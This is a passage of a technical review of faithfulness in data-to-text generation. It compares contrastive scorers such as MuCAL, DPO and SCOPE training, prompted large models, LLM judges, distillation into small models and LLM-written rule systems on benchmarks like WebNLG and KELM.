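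The scorer turns a graph and a text into vectors and measures their cosine similarity. Song and Gardent started with 33,601 pairs from WebNLG and KELM, a collection of Wikidata graphs with automatically generated text, and translated the texts from English into five other languages by machine. For a batch of graphs $g_i$ with texts $t_i^{\ell}$ in each language $\ell$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp\bigl(\sum_{\ell} \cos(t_i^{\ell}, g_i)/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_j \exp\bigl(\sum_{\ell} \cos(t_i^{\ell}, g_j)/\tau\bigr)}$$

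The other graphs in the batch serve as negatives. Song and Gardent also added hard negatives by altering one triple of the correct graph. They either swapped the subject and object, so that a parent becomes the child, or replaced the relation with a related one, such as "born in" with "lives in". To avoid synonyms, they excluded relations too similar in meaning to the original.

In the test, the MuCAL scorer had to choose the correct graph for a text from a set that included up to five altered copies. When trained with two hard negatives per graph, it chose correctly 73.5% of the time, compared with 47.3% without them. Two existing scorers, EREDAT and FactSpotter, chose correctly 41.0% and 32.7% of the time. MuCAL had an advantage because it had trained on two of the five kinds of alteration.

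A second version of MuCAL reads the graph and text together instead of encoding them separately. It found the right graph among all those in the WebNLG test set more often than the first version (86.2% against 81.6%) but scored only 24.1% on the altered graphs. Song and Gardent didn't have the resources to train it with hard negatives.

Song and Gardent built the preference pairs from 18,723 KELM graphs. Six language models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families described each graph, and the dataset's own text served as a seventh candidate. The candidate with the highest MuCAL score became the preferred text, and the one with the lowest became the rejected text. Song and Gardent then used DPO to train small models that had already been fine-tuned on KELM. They repeated the process with three other scorers in place of MuCAL.

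The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 1.5B. The 472 new graphs come from Wikidata and are on subjects the training data didn't cover, such as airlines and chemicals. METEOR compares the generated text with a reference text and counts synonyms as matches.

| Training | BLEU, KELM | BLEU, WebNLG | BLEU, new graphs | METEOR, new graphs | FactSpotter, new graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, three examples in prompt | 32.3 | 42.4 | 33.0 | 34.7 | 85.1 |
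| Fine-tuning | 40.9 | 45.4 | 30.5 | 31.2 | 81.0 |
| DPO, MuCAL with hard negatives | 36.6 | 42.8 | 35.2 | 41.1 | 93.9 |
| DPO, MuCAL reading both together | 39.6 | 44.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 | 89.2 |
| DPO, EREDAT | 30.6 | 37.2 | 31.7 | 38.6 | 95.0 |
| DPO, FactSpotter | 15.2 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 33.5 | 96.9 |
| DPO, Data-QuestEval | 28.7 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 28.1 | 92.8 |

Fine-tuning had the highest BLEU on familiar data, but on the new graphs it did worse than prompting the original model, and DPO with MuCAL did better than both. Song and Gardent conclude that preference training generalises better.

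The higher BLEU and METEOR scores on the new graphs may also reflect a change in style. A language model drafted the references for these graphs, and native speakers then edited them. DPO trained the small model towards texts mostly written by larger language models, which may have moved its style closer to that of the references. Fine-tuning the small model on the preferred texts alone would help test this explanation. The choice of scorer still mattered, since all the DPO models used the same candidates.

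The best automatic evidence of faithfulness comes from scorers that weren't used to choose the training pairs. On the new graphs, training with MuCAL raised the FactSpotter score from 81.0 to 93.9 and the Data-QuestEval score from 62.0 to 64.9. On KELM, the FactSpotter score rose from 56.9 to 91.7, but the Data-QuestEval score stayed at 71.6.

Song and Gardent didn't ask people to rate faithfulness, but they printed six examples, chosen for the largest differences in METEOR score. In one, which is close to the amoxicillin case, the graph describes valsartan only as a medication and lists its chemical identifiers. The fine-tuned model called it an "anti-hypertensive drug", which is true but not in the graph, and gave an incorrect chemical structure. The DPO model wrote that it "has a use for medication" and copied the identifiers correctly. In three other examples, both texts were faithful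 but the DPO model's was more awkward, as in "The 2009 UK Championship took place in snooker." Like SCOPE, DPO training seems to have made the text more literal.

### When the preferred text is wrong

SCOPE always trains the model to prefer the reference, even if the reference contains unsupported facts. Whether this does harm depends on how often the rejected texts contain the same facts.

Suppose 30% of the references for patients on antibiotics use the word "amoxicillin" and the rest use "antibiotics". With the probabilities used above and $\alpha = 0.5$, 45% of the rejected texts use "amoxicillin" and 40% use "antibiotics". If we consider only this word, the faithful version is preferred in $0.70 \times 0.45 \approx 32\%$ of pairs and the unfaithful version in $0.30 \times 0.40 = 12\%$, so on balance training still moves the model toward faithful text.

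If 90% of the references instead name amoxicillin, and the fine-tuned model has learned to do so at the same rate, the rejected texts say "amoxicillin" 75% of the time and "antibiotics" 17.5%. The faithful version is then preferred over the unfaithful one in $0.10 \times 0.75 = 7.5\%$ of pairs, and the unfaithful one is preferred in $0.90 \times 0.175 \approx 16\%$, so SCOPE would make the hallucination more likely. It can make the model less likely to copy additions that are occasional in the references, but it reinforces those that are standard in the dataset.

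The data-to-text tests can't confirm this, because the references in the four datasets are fairly clean. But Duong and colleagues also tested SCOPE on XSum, a set of news summaries whose references probably contain hallucinations, according to Lan and colleagues. Measured consistency with the article rose from 56.3 to 65.1, while overlap with the references (ROUGE-L) fell from 34.9 to 27.6. So the method can still improve consistency when references are noisy. WikiBio or House would be a harder test, since their references repeatedly add the same kinds of detail.

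MuCAL partly avoids this problem because the dataset's text is only one of seven candidates, and another can score higher. Its weakness is the scorer. Random scoring mistakes should largely cancel out over thousands of graphs, but a consistent bias affects every pair, and DPO trains the model to exploit it.

The alternative scorers in Song and Gardent's experiment show that this problem can be severe. Training on FactSpotter's choices produced the highest FactSpotter score on all three test sets, but BLEU on KELM fell to 15.2. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn an output into its reference as a percentage of the reference's length, reached 772 for this model. That is possible only if the outputs were many times longer than the references, and FactSpotter evidently didn't penalise the extra text. The same thing happened with Data-QuestEval, though less severely.

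A scorer that agrees well with human ratings can still be a poor source of training pairs. Gardent reports in *Neural Embeddings for Text and Knowledge Graphs* that EREDAT matched human ratings of 2,848 WebNLG texts better than any other reference-free metric tested, but training on pairs built with it lowered BLEU on KELM by about 10 points. The human ratings covered texts from existing systems, whereas DPO moves a model towards new texts, including ones that the scorer overrates.

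MuCAL held up much better, but its hard negatives only swap or replace relations. A text that has "amoxicillin" where the graph has "antibiotics" gets every relation right but includes a value that is too specific. If the scorer rates such texts slightly above faithful ones, perhaps because they read like typical medical prose, the model will learn from the preference pairs to write them.

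## How faithful current language models are without contrastive training

Researchers tested most of the contrastive methods on models that are small or old by current standards, such as T5, BART and Llama 2. Developers can now prompt much larger models without training them on the task. These models have usually had some preference training, but for general helpfulness rather than faithfulness to tables or graphs. If prompting alone makes them faithful enough, building negative examples for contrastive training may no longer be worth the effort.

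In an early result on the House dataset, ChatGPT without examples in its prompt produced fewer unsupported facts than the contrastively trained model of Hashem and colleagues. But House's references are very noisy, which puts any model trained on them at a disadvantage, so a dataset with clean references is a fairer test of fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuned T5 against four prompted models

In October 2026, Priyanka and colleagues compared the two approaches on clean data. They fine-tuned T5-large with ordinary cross-entropy training and prompted four newer models with three solved examples per input: GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), Granite 4.2 (30 billion) and Nemotron-3-Ultra (550 billion). They also fine-tuned T5-Gemma2, a recent encoder-decoder. The test data were two editions of WebNLG and DART, a larger collection that combines WebNLG and E2E with triples from Wikipedia tables.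 These are the BLEU scores:

| Model | WebNLG 2017 | WebNLG 2020 | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.6 | 54.2 | 47.9 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 55.4 | 51.5 | 45.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 55.5 | 54.0 | 45.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 53.7 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| Granite 4.2 | 52.9 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 51.9 | 52.1 | 41.8 |

The best prompted model is about 3 points behind T5-large on two of the datasets and slightly ahead on the third. In 2023, GPT-3 scored only 20.4 on WebNLG 2017. Nemotron and T5-Gemma2 have the same DART score and confidence interval to two decimal places, so one of the scores is probably a copying mistake.

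T5's remaining lead in BLEU says little about its faithfulness. BLEU and the other reference-based metrics correlated strongly with each other (0.62 to 0.92), but only weakly with an LLM judge's faithfulness ratings (0.06 to 0.36). The table shows how often that judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, found a faithfulness error or a missing triple in the WebNLG 2017 outputs:

| Model | Unfaithful: 1 triple | 3 triples | 5 triples | Triple missing: 1 triple | 3 triples | 5 triples |
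|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 4.6% | 21.5% | 30.9% | 0.9% | 13.2% | 34.3% |
| T5-Gemma2 | 4.6% | 27.2% | 40.0% | 0.7% | 14.0% | 35.5% |
| Granite 4.2 | 3.7% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 0.4% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2.6% | 10.6% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.7% | 10.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 2.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

The prompted models make fewer errors at every graph size, and their advantage grows as graphs get larger. If each triple independently carried the same risk of error as a one-triple graph, T5-large's error rate on five-triple graphs would be $1 - (1 - 0.046)^5 \approx 21\%$, but the judge found 31%. The same calculation for Nemotron gives 12%, almost exactly the observed rate, and the other prompted models had lower error rates than calculated. Grouping one-triple and two-triple graphs together hides most of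 this difference, because T5-large's error rate nearly triples between those two sizes.

The fine-tuned models' failures also tended to be worse. T5-large failed all three of the judge's faithfulness questions on 146 of 1,862 outputs, compared with 20 to 46 for the prompted models.

T5-Gemma2 is newer and several times larger than T5-large, yet the judge rated it less faithful, so recent pretraining can't fully explain the prompted models' advantage. But Priyanka and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights in T5-Gemma2 and didn't fine-tune any decoder-only model, so their experiment can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of architecture.

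### The errors that the judges missed

Human labels show a much smaller gap. The table shows how many of 220 outputs, 110 each from T5-large and Nemotron, the researchers and the judges considered unfaithful:

| Who rated the outputs | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 14 | 9 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 | 6 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 14 | 2 | 7 |

The difference between the human counts could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). GLM and the human annotators each flagged 14 T5-large outputs, but only 11 of these were the same. The two judges raised eight flags for Nemotron, of which only one was correct.

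The judges exaggerate the gap between T5-large and Nemotron. They found nearly all of T5-large's altered names, reversed relations and missing triples, but almost none of the unsupported elaborations, which account for all of Nemotron's unfaithful outputs. If one system wrote "21 y.o." for the 45-year-old patient and another wrote "amoxicillin" for "antibiotics", each would have made one error, but such a judge would probably flag only the first.

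It is unclear why the judges miss elaborations. They may accept an addition because it agrees with what they learned in pretraining, which is also the likely reason the generator wrote it. A judge that misses elaborations is badly suited to testing methods like SCOPE, which train a model to avoid plausible additions, because a method could remove every elaboration without changing the judge's score.

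Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), who organised a shared task on generating English and Spanish text from data, found that LLM judges usually rank systems in the same order as people but give them higher scores. Here, both also rank T5-large below Nemotron, but the size of the gap between the two models in the LLM judges' scores doesn't measure how many errors prompting avoids.

The human count for Nemotron may be too low. One researcher labelled all the outputs, but the second checked only those that the first researcher or a judge had marked as wrong. If the first researcher missed an elaboration, the judges were unlikely to flag it for review.

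On the other hand, better prompting might produce fewer elaborations. Priyanka and colleagues told the models not to add explanations or commentary, but didn't tell them to leave out facts that weren't in the graph. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, or set it to the minimum for GPT-5 mini. Nobody has measured how much a stricter prompt or more reasoning would help on these graphs.

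### Newly collected data, from 2024 to 2026

WebNLG has been public since 2017, so large models may have seen its test texts in pretraining. To avoid this problem, *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (Kasner and Dušek, 2024) uses new data downloaded from public sources between November 2023 and January 2024. Its test set has 100 inputs from each of five domains: weather, phones, ice hockey, health statistics and Wikidata graphs. The set has no reference texts that a model could have memorised.

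Crowd workers found at least one error in 76% to 86% of each model's outputs when Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, each with 7 billion parameters, were prompted to generate text from data. A judge based on GPT-4 found errors in 89% to 94%. GPT-3.5 did better but still made errors in 60% to 75% of its outputs. The prompt explicitly told the models not to add any information, so an instruction was not enough to prevent errors in models of that generation.

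The errors varied with the input. Descriptions of Wikidata graphs had on average 1.01 statements that the annotators couldn't check against the data and 0.11 that contradicted it. The models seem to have added material because these inputs were short and simple. When given weather data covering several days, the models made more than eight errors per forecast. When Kasner and Dušek put a sample output in the prompt without its data, the models copied names from the sample into their own texts.

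In 2026, Song and colleagues gave newer models the same test inputs. The table shows the average number of errors per output, according to GPT-5.1 as the judge:

| Prompted model | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
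| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.6 |

Qwen3 8B is about the same size as the models from 2024 but made fewer than half as many errors on weather data. GPT-4.1 made fewer than one per forecast. The exact improvement is uncertain because the LLM judge has changed, and Kasner and colleagues found only moderate agreement between LLM judges and people on this kind of text. Even so, a drop from eight errors to fewer than one is probably mostly real.

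The results for phones are worse, with GPT-4.1 making about one error per description. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better. But if GPT-5.1 misses elaborations as the DeepSeek and GLM judges did, all the figures in the table are too low.

### Whether larger models are less faithful

The title of one paper seems to contradict this progress. It is Mahapatra, Roy and Garain (2025), in *Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation Scales Exponentially with LLM Size*, who actually found that inconsistency generally *falls* as models grow. "Exponentially" describes the shape of the curve:

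$$f(x) = C e^{\beta x} + D$$

Here $f(x)$ is the inconsistency of a model with $x$ billion parameters, $C$ sets how much of it a larger model can remove, and $D$ is the inconsistency that remains however large the model is. The fitted values of $\beta$ were mostly between −1.8 and −0.6. With $\beta = -1$, the first term has fallen by 95% at 3 billion parameters, since $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$. Beyond 3 or 4 billion parameters, making the model larger reduces inconsistency almost not at all.

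The experiment covered 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters from the older Pythia, OPT and BLOOM families. Mahapatra and colleagues fine-tuned each model on E2E, ViGGO, WebNLG, DART and WikiTableText, a set of descriptions of Wikipedia tables. They measured inconsistency as one minus the score from each of four automatic metrics and did not use human ratings.

They then compared the exponential curve with a power law, $Ax^{\alpha} + B$. They checked how well each curve predicted models left out of the fit, tested whether it explained the scores better than a flat line did, and used Vuong's test to choose between the two curves. The exponential usually did better for OPT and Pythia. For BLOOM, many of the fits failed the comparison with a flat line.

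These statistics are too weak to establish an exact formula. Each curve has three adjustable parameters but is fitted to only the five to eight models in a family. Some fits were unstable, and in one case the power law's prediction error for a left-out model exceeded $10^{19}$, although inconsistency can only range from 0 to 1. Vuong's test also relies on an approximation meant for large samples.

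The floor $D$ is also hard to interpret, because the metrics come from work on prose and even a perfectly faithful description of a table may score below the maximum. Part of the inconsistency that remains in the largest models could therefore be metric error.

It is still plausible that errors fall steeply at first as models grow and then more slowly, and the newer results fit this pattern. In English, Kochelka and colleagues measured mean faithfulness scores of 4.70 out of 5 for small models, 4.94 for medium ones and 4.97 for large ones. The Qwen3 results on newly collected data suggest that the slowdown comes at larger model sizes when inputs are long, since errors on weather data kept falling between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Mahapatra and colleagues couldn't have seen this because their datasets have short inputs.

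Mahapatra and colleagues did find one case where larger models did worse: with greedy decoding or beam search, inconsistency rose with model size on E2E and ViGGO. They suggest that the larger models overfitted these narrow domains, or that choosing the most probable words reproduced errors in the training texts. If either explanation is right, the problem comes from fine-tuning and is not a reason to avoid large prompted models.

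### Training small models without text from the target domain

Some developers need a small model because it is cheaper or because it can run on their own computers. Song and colleagues found a way to train one for a new domain without reference texts or negative examples:

1. Fine-tune Qwen3 32B on WebNLG, with the graphs rewritten in the file formats of the target domains.
2. Have this model, the teacher, describe data from the target domain.
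3. Train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the teacher's descriptions with ordinary cross-entropy.

They had only 100 training inputs per domain, so they made more by taking subsets of each input's facts and by changing some of the values. A subset of the patient record might contain only the age and diagnosis. From the 100 Wikidata inputs, they made 65,256 training examples. These are the average numbers of errors per output, again according to GPT-5.1:

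| Model and training | Wikidata | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, WebNLG only (the teacher) | 0.09 | 0.02 | 1.86 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 1.7B, WebNLG only | 0.37 | 1.49 | 16.66 | 2.16 | 2.61 | 4.7 |
| 1.7B, teacher's texts for 100 inputs | 0.25 | 0.26 | 6.78 | 1.38 | 3.94 | 2.5 |
| 1.7B, teacher's texts for the expanded set | 0.10 | 0.03 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 1.2 |

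Training on WebNLG alone helped the large model but made the small one much worse, especially on weather. WebNLG graphs have at most seven triples, while a weather input has over 3,000 tokens, and the small model probably couldn't generalize from such short inputs to such long ones. Training the small model on the expanded set of examples cut its errors to about half the number it made when prompted.

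Song and colleagues report that small models trained this way beat both GPT-4.1 and the prompted Qwen3 32B in four of the five domains. That count uses whichever small model did best in each domain. The version in the last row beats both in three.

The best small model had learned not to add facts but still misread the data. It made 0.05 uncheckable statements per output, compared with 0.53 when Song and colleagues only prompted a model of the same size. But it still made 1.13 incorrect statements per output, while the large models made between 0.14 and 0.50. The small model covered more of the input than other models of its size, so it didn't avoid additions by writing less.

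These results suggest that contrastive training is not the only way to reduce elaboration. The teacher learned to avoid unsupported facts from carefully matched WebNLG texts, which rarely contain them, and it passed this tendency on. Human raters and GPT-5.1 ranked the systems in broadly the same order.

### Rules written by a language model

A developer can also have the language model write a program that generates the text. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had Llama 3 70B write short Python rules for WebNLG, each for one combination of relations. For the patient record, a rule might end with "is given {treatment}". It would insert the record's value, "antibiotics", because no step in the program predicts a likely drug.

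Llama 3 receives a training graph and its reference text and writes code to produce a similar text. A program runs the code and accepts it as a rule if the output differs from the reference by no more than about five single-character edits. Otherwise, Llama 3 receives the faulty output or error message and tries again. This process produced 3,408 rules, and synthetic examples added about 110,000 more.

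Five experts checked the outputs for 75 graphs without knowing which system had written them:

| System | Major hallucinations | Minor hallucinations | Omissions | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART-base | 33% | 20% | 19% | 53.3 |
| Python rules | 13% | 4% | 8% | 42.5 |
| Prompted Llama 3 70B | 7% | 8% | 7% | 38.3 |

The least faithful system again has the highest BLEU score. The rule-based system produced significantly fewer major hallucinations than BART, but it differs from prompted Llama 3 by only about five outputs, which could be chance. Llama 3's pretraining data may also have included WebNLG.

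Warczyński and colleagues attribute the fixed rules' hallucinations to mistakes in the code and unsupported facts in the synthetic references. The acceptance test can let such facts into the rules. If a reference says "amoxicillin" and the record says "antibiotics", a rule that correctly inserts the record's value produces text at least seven edits away from the reference and is rejected, while a rule that always writes "amoxicillin" passes.

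Such an error is easy to correct, however. A programmer took three minutes on average to fix each of five faulty outputs, and a corrected rule stays correct for every later input that uses it. The rules also processed the whole test set in 3 seconds on an ordinary processor, whereas BART took 249 seconds on a graphics card. Their main weakness is new relations, because if no rule fits, the program prints the subject, relation and object in a row.

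### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have tested contrastive or preference training on a 2026 model with tables or graphs as input. The closest recent work is probably *TrueBrief*, from January 2026, but it deals with summaries of prose.

Priyanka and colleagues trained their T5-large only with cross-entropy, so their comparison doesn't fill this gap. The comparison shows that prompting can match or beat ordinary fine-tuning, but not whether contrastive training would reduce the elaborations that remain in a model like Nemotron.

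An experiment could compare how often four versions of one current open model add unsupported details: the model with an ordinary prompt, with a prompt that forbids additions, after fine-tuning on clean references, and after preference training on pairs that differ by a single unsupported detail. People would have to mark the unsupported details, and 110 outputs per version would not be enough. If these details occur in 8% of outputs and a method halves that rate, the experiment would need roughly 530 outputs per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.
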